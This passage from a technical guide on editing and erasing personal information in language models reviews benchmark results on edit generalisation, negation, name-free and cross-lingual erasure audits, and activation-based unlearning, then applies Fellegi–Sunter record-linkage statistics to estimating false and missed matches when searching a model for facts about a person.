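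On the RippleEdits benchmark, ROME's score for logical generalisation on GPT-J was 53.8% for random entities but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular entity has more consequences for the model to infer. Private individuals may be easier in this respect, although they can only be tested if the model has learned enough about them.

Huang and colleagues' analysis shows why spread and damage are hard to separate. Suppose an edit with key *k* must leave a layer's output for another fact exactly as it was. The largest change it can make to the output for its own key is then

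*B* ‖*k*‖ √(1 − *d*²)

where *B* limits the size of the weight change and *d* is the cosine similarity of the two keys. At a similarity of 0.6, the edit keeps 80% of its possible strength, and at 0.96 only 28%. For prompts that begin with the same name, and so share a key, *d* is 1 and no change is possible without altering the output for the person's other facts.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

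*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) questions whether even successful edits change what a model has learned. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the sentence ends in "is not".

The study tested nine editing methods on four datasets, with 2,000 edits each. It also reversed the test by using "is not English" as the edit. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B produced the edited answer after MEMIT. Only the first column of results should be high.

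| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The other methods produced a similar pattern. On Wiki-Counterfact, the models rarely gave the edited answer to a negated question, although Liu and colleagues describe the failure as total.

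After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact questions, but judged only 37.3% of the same facts true when they were presented as true-or-false statements. Random guessing on the true-or-false test would score 50%. Most other combinations of method and dataset also showed a large drop, and in most of the exceptions the edits had worked poorly to begin with.

Liu and colleagues conclude that editing creates a shortcut from the name to the new answer that largely ignores the words between them. This fits Qin and colleagues' tests, where an edit raised the probability of the new answer almost equally in sentences with and without "not", and the two versions had very similar gradients. Their abstract lists negation among the failures with low similarity, but their results show the opposite. Gradient similarity may therefore predict where an edit spreads, including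 to statements it should not affect.

Some models may handle negation badly even without an edit, so a provider should put the same questions to the original model for comparison.

A provider might try to correct the false accusation against the Norwegian man by editing in a denial, such as that he was not convicted of murder. If the edit has the effect shown in the last column of the table, it could strengthen the link between his name and the conviction. None of these studies tested accusations, but the risk is a good reason to avoid denials as edit targets.

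### Whether reasoning or better training repairs the edits

Writing out intermediate steps helps with some editing methods because it turns one hard question into several easy ones. In Zhong and colleagues' test, it raised ROME's score on GPT-J from 7.4% to 19.9%, about half of the unedited model's 39.5%. *EngramEdit* (2026), which edits the lookup memory of Engram models, gained accuracy from step-by-step reasoning on two-, three- and four-step questions, while three other methods lost accuracy on all of them. EngramEdit probably gained accuracy because each written step contains the names that activate the edited memory.

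Yao and colleagues instead changed the training with CaKE, which fine-tunes all layers on small puzzles that require the new fact. One puzzle lists the colours several people are wearing, and the answer is the citizenship of the person in green. Llama 3 8B answered 57.3% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions correctly after CaKE, compared with 17.6% after ROME, 10.1% after AlphaEdit and 27.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts. The 70B version reached 53.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 65.4% with CaKE, so a larger model can work out more of the consequences without special training.

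*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports higher scores with Qwen3. After training on stories and multi-step questions about the new facts, the model correctly answered 83% to 87% of questions that depended on MQuAKE edits. Putting the correct facts in the prompt still worked better, with scores of 90% to 94%.

Supplying facts in the prompt requires software that finds the right ones. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system that retrieves facts at each step, scored 73.3% on edited MQuAKE questions, close to the 76.1% that the underlying model scored without edits. The score fell to 47.8% when the system retrieved 100 documents per step, since one wrong match can make every later step wrong. Prompting suits corrections better than erasure because the old facts remain in the model's weights.

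These results address much of the criticism about multi-step questions, but less of that about negation. CaKE's main experiments contain no negated or true-or-false questions, and a model could learn to pass a new answer along a chain while still ignoring the word "not". But CaKE's puzzles make the model use the words around the name, so CaKE would be a good candidate for Liu and colleagues' tests.

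A provider's own tests should also record how an answer fails. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an answer based on the old fact a score of 0 and an irrelevant answer a score of 1. Scoring the old fact lower makes sense for personal data, where the old answer is usually what prompted the complaint.

The tests should also include questions with a document attached. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) found that after a thousand edits, a model was much worse at judging when to believe a document, even about facts that nobody had edited. Its multiple-choice reasoning was as good as before, so a standard test would not have shown the damage.

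## Check aliases, descriptions and indirect questions

Most tests of an edit or erasure use the person's usual name, but users can refer to them in other ways. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, defines erasing an identity broadly enough to include queries that use aliases and descriptions. A provider can test whether an erasure covers these queries with an audit that never uses the person's usual name.

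### A name-free audit

Suppose a provider has erased a model's knowledge of Mia Müller, who also writes as M. K. Lund. The table gives one question of each kind and what a correct answer would suggest.

| Kind of question | Example | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Where was M. K. Lund born? | The erasure depended on the spelling of one name |
| Description | Where was the novelist who works for Brandt in Hamburg born? | Her job and work still lead to other facts about her |
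| Relation | Who is Tom Berg's wife? | A fact that also concerns someone else has survived |
| Masked name | [Name removed] is married to Tom Berg. Which novel did she write? | Facts about her are still linked to each other |
| Another language | ¿Dónde nació la autora de *Winterhafen*? | The erasure did not reach every language |
| Multi-step | In which German state was the author of *Winterhafen* born? | The model can still use her birthplace without stating it |

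A correct answer may also be a guess, especially when there are few options, as with German states, so it helps to ask the same question about an invented novel.

The provider should also put every question to the original model. If the original model cannot answer a question, the edited model's failure to answer it is not evidence of erasure. Questions without a name are harder even for an unedited model. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) gave models a description of an unnamed person and asked which of several other facts concerned the same person. On lesser-known actors, GPT-5.4 got 77.6% right when the question included the name and 56.9% when it did not.

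### Names that return in the reasoning

Maharjan and Liu tried to erase Elon Musk from Qwen3-8B with three unlearning methods, then tested it only on questions it had answered correctly before. It still answered 58% to 69% of them correctly, and it wrote his name in its step-by-step reasoning for about 90% to 94% of them. An auditor who read only the final answers would not have seen how often the model still produced his name.

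For lesser-known people, by contrast, names never appeared in the reasoning after erasure with negative preference optimisation, yet the model still chose the right fact 60% to 90% of the time. Maharjan and Liu suggest that it had kept direct links between the facts. If so, a filter for the person's name would not catch the leak. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the answers may have been lucky guesses, and scores such as 60.0%, 62.5% and 90.0% suggest that there were few questions. The result still matters because most people who ask for erasure are closer in fame to this group than to Musk.

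A low score can also be misleading. After erasure, Llama 3 8B answered only 35% to 40% of the Musk questions correctly, but its accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep also fell, to between 37% and 52%, so much of its apparent forgetting was probably general damage.

### Activation signatures

ERUF (Entity Representation Unlearning Framework) tries to weaken the pattern of activations that a person produces, instead of only changing the answers. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tested it on ten musicians and one band, using 5,824 prompts built from 604 triples. It has three stages:

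1. **Find the signature.** The software records MLP activations on prompts about the target and on prompts about other entities, and puts them on a common scale. The signature is the average for the target minus the average for the others.
2. **Suppress that direction.** A small add-on splits the vector at chosen layers into a part along the signature and a part at right angles to it. It shrinks the first part and leaves the second alone.
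3. **Distil the change into an adapter.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights. The researchers train it to prefer the suppressed answers to the original ones, and to give less probability to the original answers and the target's name. Other terms in the training keep the model close to its old behaviour on unrelated prompts. The add-on is then no longer needed.

For example, if the signature points along the first axis and the vector is (3, 4), the add-on shrinks the 3 and keeps the 4. A gate controls how much it shrinks:

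gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6(*z* − 3)))

Here *z* is how many standard deviations the vector's component along the signature is above its usual value. The gate is 0.04 at *z* = 1, so the add-on does almost nothing, and rises to 0.96 at *z* = 5.

The signatures separated the targets best in the middle and later layers, whereas most entity cells are in early layers. This may be because ERUF averages activations over the whole prompt, not just the end of the name. Every prompt used to find the signatures contained the name, so questions without it test whether the method generalises.

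An adapter is also separate from the original weights unless the provider merges the two, so anyone who has an open model could run it without the adapter.

### When the name disappears but related words do not

Mahmood and colleagues compared two measures. The subject mention rate is the share of prompts to which the model responds with the target's name. EL10 is meant to indicate how active the target remains inside the model. It is the total probability of up to ten words associated with the target, summed over the first ten steps of the response, after erasure divided by the same total before erasure. A value below 1 means these words became less probable.

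| Method and model | Mention rate | EL10 |
|---|---|---|
| ERUF, Llama 3.1-8B | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| ERUF, Qwen 14B | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| ERUF, Llama 3B | 0% | 3.06 |
| ERUF, DeepSeek 8B | 0% | 6.19 |
| ERUF, Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 11.03 |
| ReGLU, Llama 8B | 1.5% | 13.13 |
| OPT-OUT, Llama 8B | 50.0% | 1.62 |
| LUNAR, Llama 8B | 56.1% | 7.57 |
| SimNPO, Llama 8B | 72.7% | 0.82 |

In four of these rows, the name almost disappears while EL10 rises above 1. The researchers call this obfuscation. A model that has learned to avoid a singer's name may give more probability to the singer's albums or awards, and a reader could recognise the singer from those.

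The training penalties seem to matter. In an ablation on Llama 3.1-8B, EL10 was 0.07 with the full method, 1.28 without the penalty on the name, and 1.10 without the penalty on the original answers. Of the three gate settings tested, only the default kept EL10 below 1, so ERUF may need careful tuning for each model.

EL10 is a proxy because it measures the model's internal representation only indirectly, through the probabilities of output words. It also covers at most ten words, so it could miss an old address. ERUF's training penalises the name, and pieces of the name can be among the ten words, which may make the result look better than it is. EL10 is a ratio, so it can also exaggerate tiny changes. In one run of the gate test, EL10 was 10.4, but the probability had risen only from about 0.00001 to 0.0001.

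The researchers therefore also measured how far the activations moved. In Llama 3.1-8B, the activations moved 5.9 times as far on prompts about the targets as on unrelated prompts. This shows that the change was selective, but it doesn't show that the information is gone.

### How much indirect questions recovered

The main test used indirect and adversarial prompts on Llama 3.1-8B. Mahmood and colleagues counted a target as recovered if any of three things happened:

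- the response named the target;
- it contained at least 15% of the associated keywords;
- the model gave words linked to the target a probability of at least 2%.

ERUF reduced the recovery rate from 63.89% before unlearning to 20.15%. The rate was 54.41% after OPT-OUT, 70.22% after LUNAR, 72.12% after ReGLU and 74.63% after SimNPO, so three of the four comparison methods did worse than no unlearning. ReGLU's responses named the target about as rarely as ERUF's (9.57% and 9.54%), and the large gap between their recovery rates comes from the keywords and probabilities.

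| Kind of prompt | Before | ERUF | Four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 12.9% | 54.5–84.9% |
| Alias | 88.9% | 22.5% | 69.7–93.9% |
| Description | 69.7% | 21.3% | 52.5–85.9% |
| Relation | 79.0% | 15.5% | 55.1–90.9% |
| Masked name | 40.0% | 21.7% | 38.2–63.6% |
| Answer in another language | 84.5% | 32.8% | 71.0–93.8% |
| Pressure to answer | 69.7% | 34.1% | 59.4–72.7% |

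The rule is deliberately permissive and could count a response because it contained a few ordinary words about music, so these rates don't measure how often the model revealed a fact. But the same rule applied to every method, so ERUF's advantage is probably real. The other methods were not designed to resist adversarial prompts.

ERUF did less well on questions that other researchers had written. On RWKU questions about four of the musicians, the score fell from 74.2 to 36.2 on direct questions, but only from 78.8 to 60.1 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell from 90 to 80.

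Erasing some people also affected others. In a separate test, the researchers erased five celebrities and then another five. The first five did not reappear after the second round, but the first round alone had lowered the second group's mention rate from 80% to 57%. Like the damage from Consistency-Aware Editing, this means a provider needs to test the model on people who did not request erasure.

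### Multi-step questions

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* compares direct questions with six kinds of multi-step question. One kind replaces the person's name with an alias. Most of the others can keep the name but leave the erased fact unstated. For example, a model that has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a French citizen should not be able to name the continent where he held citizenship.

The benchmark score is the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removes, so a fall from 80% to 20% gives a score of 75%. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1-8B. A chain links two facts, and an elimination question rules out the other possible answers.

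| Method | Direct | Alias | Chain | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 69.1% | 82.8% | 33.3% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 71.9% | 59.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 39.8% | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 81.6% | 33.0% | 81.3% |

A task vector is the change in weights from training on the unwanted facts, and the provider subtracts it from the model. RMU disturbs the model's activations on those facts. Gradient ascent removed more accuracy on chains than on direct questions, so multi-step questions were not always better at exposing what remained. But after the first three methods, the model kept about two thirds of its accuracy on elimination questions. An audit that used only one kind of multi-step question could therefore overstate or understate how much was removed.

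The study also applied three methods of recovering erased answers, none of which supplied new information about the facts. Across three models and six unlearning methods, answers to multi-step questions were recovered at a higher rate than answers to direct questions in 40 of 54 comparisons, at a lower rate in 12, and at the same rate in two. The differences were often small. An answer such as "Europe" is also easier to guess than "France", so some of the recovered multi-step answers may not show that the erased fact survived.

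### Old answers that return in context

An edited model can also return to its old answer when other text comes before the question. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. In its example, an edit changes Llama 3 8B's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes a plain sentence with "Donald Trump", but returns to "Joe Biden" if the prompt starts with a question about whether Biden is the president.

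In one test, Xie and colleagues placed an encyclopedia summary of the old answer before the prompt. The old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55.0% after ROME and 52.8% after MEMIT, although all three methods had a 100% success rate on the plain prompts. The researchers had selected cases that showed the problem, so these figures compare the methods on difficult cases and do not show how often edits fail in general.

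The researchers traced much of the effect to attention heads in later layers. Switching off the most important heads after a ROME edit lowered the probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% but raised that of the new answer only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the heads explain only part of the reversal. The researchers found similar heads in models after unlearning. These findings are consistent with Geva and colleagues' evidence that attention weights can link names to answers.

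The model may instead be copying the old answer from the preceding text without recalling anything. A provider could check by repeating the test with a different wrong answer in that text. If the model repeats that answer just as often, the problem is mainly copying. But either cause could bring back a false accusation when a user pastes it into a chatbot.

### Erasure across languages

FAME (Fictional Actors for Multilingual Erasure) is a benchmark of 1,000 invented actors in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, with 20 facts about each actor. In *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) taught the facts to two small Llama models, then used five methods to try to remove some of the actors.

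Answers about the removed actors were scored by how closely they matched the correct text. The larger model scored 49.2 before unlearning, and a version trained without those actors scored 29.2. The five unlearning methods scored between 32.4 and 49.7, and the best one trained the model to say that it did not know. When only some facts about each person had to be removed, the same method scored 39.5, compared with 29.6 for a model trained without those facts. Removing only some facts was therefore harder, and many real requests concern a single detail.

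Refusals can also reveal who has been erased. When asked for one removed actor's birth date, the retrained model gave a wrong date, while the model trained to refuse responded that it was not well versed in the subject. This refusal suggests that the actor was once in the training data.

However, FAME does not show whether erasure in one language carries over to another. Each actor appears in only one language, and Savelli and colleagues combine the results for all five languages. Every question also contains the actor's full name.

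Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama 3.1-8B the same facts about recent events in ten languages, erased them in one language, and asked about them in all ten. With one method, erasing the facts in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English, on a scale from 0 to 1, while erasing them in English left a score of only 0.009 in Bengali.

Average scores hid such failures. When the aim was to remove the facts everywhere, all six methods scored below 0.17 on average in the other languages, compared with 0.21 for a model that had never learned the facts. But scores on similar facts that the model should have kept also fell, from 0.76 to 0.43 at best, so much of the apparent success was damage to the model. Rewording the questions changed the scores on erased facts by less than four points on average. A provider with little time may therefore learn more by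 testing in a new language than by testing another paraphrase.

Even the script a question is written in can affect the result of a forgetting test. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes a Llama 3 model from which researchers erased invented authors in English. The model passed a standard statistical test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when the questions used Hindi script.

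Whether erasing information in one language also erases it in another seems to depend on how close the languages are. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) finds that forgetting mostly stays within one language, with some spread between pairs such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) links the spread to shared scripts, language families and the amount of each language in the original training data. A provider should test the languages in which people write about the person, and at least one with a different script.

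### How to read a pass

Suppose the edited model answers none of 200 name-free questions about Mia Müller, all of which the original model answered correctly. This is good evidence that those questions no longer work, but not that the model holds nothing about her. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, acknowledges that its own leakage scores have the same limit, because new kinds of question may still recover the information.

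Lizzo and Heck recommend that researchers report which ways of retrieving the information they tested. They distinguish the original test questions from versions with the same meaning, such as translations, and from deliberate attempts to recover the information. A model that passes one of these three levels of testing may still fail the next.

A provider's report to Müller could state that the model gave no correct answers to 200 questions in German and English, which referred to him through one alias, five descriptions and three related people. The report should also state how many questions of each kind the provider asked, whether it checked the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and which version of the model it tested. If Müller then asks about Polish, the provider has to run the questions in Polish before it can answer him.

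## Estimate false and missed matches with record linkage

A provider can report how many test questions the edited model failed, but the list of facts behind those questions may contain errors. It may include facts about a namesake (false matches) or omit facts about the person that the investigator wrongly rejected (missed matches). Statisticians have the same problem when they combine files that don't share an identification number for each person. They use methods known as record linkage to estimate how often each error occurs.

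### How the Fellegi–Sunter method compares records

In 1959 Newcombe and colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. No single field was reliable. In one pair, for example, the husband's surname was "Ayad" in one record and "Ayot" in the other. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) reports that the program found about 98.3% of the true matches and that about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

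Ten years later Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, gave the approach a mathematical basis. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) still calls their framework the canonical one. It compares two records field by field, and needs two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person.
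- *u* is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free linkage program Splink, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. If dates of birth are mostly recorded correctly, *m* might be 0.98. Two strangers born within the same 30 years have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a date of birth, so *u* is about 0.0001. Two strangers have the same sex about half the time, so agreement on sex is weak evidence of a match.

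The weight of an agreement is

*w* = log₂(*m* / *u*)

and the weight of a disagreement is log₂[(1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*)]. Each extra unit of weight doubles the odds that the records match. For the date of birth, agreement has a weight of 13.3 and disagreement a weight of −5.6.

If the fields are independent among true matches, and also among non-matches, the weights can be added. The sum starts with the weight of the prior odds, the odds that two records match before anyone has compared them. In Splink's example, the prior weight is −6.67. The forename, surname and email address add 4.74, 6.49 and 8.00, while the date of birth and city subtract 1.97 and 1.12. The total is about 9.5, which corresponds to a 99.9% chance of a match.

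Agreement on a rare name is stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one. If a share *p* of people have a certain surname, a different person's record will show it with probability *p*, so the ratio *m*/*u* is roughly 1/*p*. Agreement on a surname shared by one person in 100 multiplies the odds of a match by about 100, and agreement on a surname shared by one in 10,000 multiplies them by about 10,000. A missing name gets a weight of zero because it is not evidence for or against a match.

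Agreement can also come in degrees. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2020), in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, linked Californian voter lists that a scanner had partly misread, sometimes turning "Adams" into "dams". They scored how similar two strings were and grouped the scores into levels, each with its own *m* and *u*.

### Two thresholds and human review

The method accepts pairs whose weight is above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one. People review the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, no other rule based on the same comparisons leaves fewer pairs to review.

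The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used the probabilistic method alongside other methods to link the 2021 census of England and Wales to a follow-up survey. People reviewed every match that only the probabilistic method had proposed, because even the highest-scoring ones included a few errors. Two reviewers judged each pair, and a third opinion settled any disagreement.

The ONS then estimated how many matches it had missed. It sampled 800 of the 12,221 unmatched survey records and searched the census for each one by hand. It found 12 matches, which implies about 184 missed matches in total, against some 448,000 correct ones. By this estimate, the linkage had found 99.96% of the true matches.

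### How to estimate *m* and *u*

The most direct way to estimate *m* and *u* is to label a sample of pairs as matches or non-matches and count how often each field agrees in each group. The ONS first estimated *m* from pairs that strict rules had matched, then updated it as reviewers confirmed harder matches. It estimated *u* from random pairs, since two records drawn at random almost never belong to the same person.

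Without labels, statisticians usually use expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current *m*, *u* and prior odds to calculate the probability that each pair is a match.
2. Recalculate *m*, *u* and the prior odds, counting each pair as a match to the extent of that probability.

Suppose three pairs have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a field agrees for the first two. The new *m* for that field is (0.9 + 0.6) / 1.6 = 0.94, and the new *u* is (0.1 + 0.4) / 1.4 = 0.36. The program repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

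EM can settle on a poor solution, especially when matches are rare. Splink's *Training rationale* notes that a billion random pairs might include only 1,000 matches. It recommends estimating *u* from random pairs and the prior odds from strict matching rules, leaving only *m* to EM. To get the prior odds, the user has to guess what share of the matches the strict rules find. A guess of 60% or 95% when the truth is 80% changes the prior weight by less than half a unit, which is usually harmless when linking files. The error matters more in a search for facts about a person, where the number of true items is part of the answer, because guessing 60% instead of 80% would overstate that number by a third.

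### From record pairs to facts and neurons

An investigator could use the same calculation to judge whether a candidate concerns the entity. A candidate might be a fact the model states, a sparse autoencoder feature, or a neuron. The pair would then consist of the reference record and the candidate.

No published study appears to have applied record linkage to a language model's internals, so this use of it is a proposal. Researchers have mostly used language models to link ordinary records instead. *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026), for example, uses a model's knowledge that "Lutte ouvrière" is the French party known in English as "Workers' Struggle". The closest work on internals may be *Enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, a blog post about GPT-2 neurons that tend to separate familiar two-word names from unfamiliar ones. It reports false positives and false negatives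 but does not use linkage statistics to estimate their rates.

Three fields could serve for the comparison:

- **Name.** For a fact, this is the name in the model's statement. For a neuron or feature, it is the name in the texts that activate it most.
- **Context.** The same texts agree if they contain another detail from the reference record, such as an employer or home town.
- **Suppression.** For a neuron or feature, the investigator suppresses it and checks whether the model loses facts about this entity but not about others. For a fact, the investigator suppresses the model's representation of the entity and checks whether the model loses that fact but keeps similar facts about other people.

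The investigator should estimate *m* and *u* separately for facts, features and neurons, because a test that works well for one may work badly for another.

### A worked example

All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Field and result | *m* | *u* | Ratio *m*/*u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name: exact | 0.70 | 0.01 | 70 | 6.1 |
| Name: partial | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Name: absent | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.105 | −3.2 |
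| Context: agrees | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Context: disagrees | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.222 | −2.2 |
| Suppression: affects only the target | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 4.9 |
| Suppression: any other result | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.408 | −1.3 |

Suppose Mia Müller also writes under a pen name that the reference record does not list. A fact stated under the pen name has no recognised name, but its context agrees and suppression affects only her, so its ratio is 0.105 × 8 × 30 = 25.3. A fact about another Mia Müller has the exact name, but the other two fields disagree, so its ratio is 70 × 0.222 × 0.408 = 6.35. The fact stated under the pen name therefore ranks higher.

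Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates concern her. The prior odds are then 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. The next table shows how many candidates of each kind to expect.

| Name | Context agrees | Suppression affects only her | Ratio | Chance it concerns her | True items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | Yes | 16,800 | 99% | 33.6 | 0.2 |
| Partial | Yes | Yes | 1,200 | 92% | 9.6 | 0.8 |
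| Exact | No | Yes | 467 | 82% | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| Exact | Yes | No | 229 | 70% | 22.4 | 9.7 |
| Partial | No | Yes | 33.3 | 25% | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Absent | Yes | Yes | 25.3 | 20% | 4.8 | 18.8 |
| Partial | Yes | No | 16.3 | 14% | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Exact | No | No | 6.35 | 6% | 5.6 | 87.3 |
| All other combinations | | | Below 1 | 0.07% | 6.8 | 9,735.5 |

If the investigator accepts every candidate with a ratio of at least 16, the rule misses 12.4% of the true items and accepts 0.78% of the others. Because there are 9,900 others, even this low rate produces about 77 false matches. The accepted list also contains about 88 true items, so nearly half of it concerns someone or something else.

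The number of false matches grows with the number of candidates. Accepting 0.78% of the roughly half a million neurons in Qwen2.5-7B would produce around 3,900 false matches. An investigator who searches every neuron needs a much higher threshold or tests that are much harder to pass by chance.

### Where to set the thresholds

A ratio of 16 is low for this pool of candidates, since the weakest items it admits have only a 14% chance of concerning Müller. Binette and Steorts describe a way to choose a threshold from the costs of each error, which the statistician Benjamin Tepping proposed in 1968. A candidate is worth accepting if

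(chance it is true) × (cost of missing it) > (chance it is false) × (cost of accepting it)

With prior odds of 1 to 99, a threshold of 16 makes sense if missing a true item is about six times as bad as accepting a false one. That might be reasonable for a list of items to investigate further, but it would be hard to justify for a forget set, which needs stronger evidence.

Human review reduces the conflict between these aims. Suppose the investigator automatically accepts ratios of 200 or more and reviews those between 16 and 200. The automatically accepted matches include 74 true items and about 12 false ones. The reviewer gets 78 candidates, of which about 14 are true. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the final list still has 88 true items but about 12 false matches instead of 77.

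Lowering the bottom threshold to 6 would also send the reviewer the candidates whose only support is an exact name match. This would reduce the share of missed items from 12.4% to 6.8%, but increase the number of candidates to read from 78 to 171. The extra reading may be worthwhile if the person has asked for the removal of something harmful.

Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, describe the choice of thresholds in practice as subjective. A provider should therefore choose its thresholds before it sees which ones would make its search look most complete, and state them and the error rates it expected.

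### Errors caused by blocking

Comparing every record in one file with every record in another quickly becomes too much work, since two files of 100,000 records each produce ten billion pairs. Most projects therefore use blocking, which limits comparison to pairs that share some feature. The ONS mainly compared records with the same postcode, because more than 98% of true matches in the previous census had shared one.

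Blocking would save computation in a search of a model by limiting suppression tests to candidates that contain at least part of the name, but it would discard every alias item that the reference record does not cover. According to Fellegi and Sunter, blocking raises the miss rate by exactly the total *m* of the discarded combinations that would otherwise have been accepted or reviewed. In the example, that is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 4.8%, so the miss rate rises from 12.4% to 17.2%.

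An investigator can't detect this loss from the remaining candidates alone. Murray (2016) points out in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* that error rates estimated after blocking usually describe only the pairs that blocking kept. In the example, 90 true items remain after blocking, and the rule rejects 7.2 of them. An investigator who measured misses only among those 90 would report a miss rate of 8%, less than half the real rate.

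Murray describes a common remedy, which is to keep a pair if it agrees on any one of several features. Here the investigator could keep candidates that match either the name or the context:

| Candidates kept for comparison | Number | True items found | False matches | Real miss rate | Miss rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 88 | 77 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Exact or partial name | 585 | 83 | 58 | 17.2% | 8.0% |
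| Exact or partial name, or context | 1,534 | 88 | 77 | 12.4% | 10.6% |

Accepting either feature recovers all the alias items that the name block lost and still avoids about 85% of the suppression tests. Accuracy is unaffected here only because candidates with neither feature could not reach the threshold.

Blocking errors are difficult to measure on real data. If two blocking features are independent, statisticians can estimate how many matches blocking misses from how many each feature keeps and how many both keep. But Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, say such features are rare. It would be safer to skip blocking for a random sample of candidates and run all the tests on them.

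Even a search without blocking covers only the candidates that earlier searches found. Estimating how many items those searches missed requires another method, such as the capture–recapture calculation in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026).

### Fields that are not independent

The calculation multiplies the ratios for name, context and suppression as if they were independent, but often they won't be. Two people called Mia Müller are both likely to live in a German-speaking country, so a namesake's facts will agree with the context more often than random facts will. A neuron that responds to the word "Müller" may also pass the suppression test if none of the comparison entities has that surname.

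Suppose that half of the other candidates with her exact name also agree on context, instead of one in ten. The correct ratio for an exact name with matching context and a failed suppression test would then be 46, but the investigator, still assuming one in ten, would calculate 229. False matches would rise from 77 to 116, and nearly all the extra ones would be facts that look convincing because they concern a similar person.

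Dependence does not always make linkage much less accurate. Fellegi and Sunter expected linkage to withstand it well if the files contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts cite later work in which modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields were weak but made little difference when they were strong. But the estimated error rates can be wrong even when the linkage decisions are accurate, and Dasylva and colleagues report that the independence assumption has often biased these estimates. An investigator needs accurate error rates to state how much a search missed.

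One solution is to treat name and context as a single field with six levels, such as "exact name, matching context", and estimate *m* and *u* for each level. This avoids assuming that the two fields are conditionally independent, but each level needs enough labelled examples. The suppression test should also include several namesakes among the comparison entities, so that a neuron that responds only to the surname fails the test.

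EM is particularly risky here because it can fit any two groups that explain the pattern of agreements. If 1,000 candidates are about a famous namesake and 100 are about the intended person, EM may separate the namesake's facts from everything else and label them as the matches. The estimates would look stable but describe the wrong person. Starting from a few labelled items about the intended person would help prevent this.

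### Neurons that serve several entities

Record linkage normally assumes that each record belongs to one person, so if record A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Many linkage programs also enforce one-to-one matching, where accepting one link rules out others. Neither rule holds for neurons, because the city of Madrid and the club Atlético de Madrid can share an entity cell.

The investigator should therefore ask about each entity separately and skip any step that assigns a neuron to its best match. The suppression field also needs a third result, "affects the target and others". With only two results, a shared neuron counts as a disagreement, although it may be essential to recalling facts about the person. The third result would keep such neurons under consideration without marking them as safe to change.

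### Items that only partly concern the entity

Two birth records either belong to the same person or do not, but whether a candidate concerns an entity is less clear-cut. The fact that Tom Berg is married to a novelist gives information about Müller without naming her, and a neuron might reduce recall of only a few facts about her.

The investigator needs a rule for such cases before labelling anything. For facts, the label could be "yes" if the statement would reveal something about Müller to a reader who already has the reference record. For neurons, it could require a minimum drop in recall across a fixed set of questions. Changing the minimum changes *m*, *u* and the number of true items, so error rates are comparable only between searches that used the same rule.

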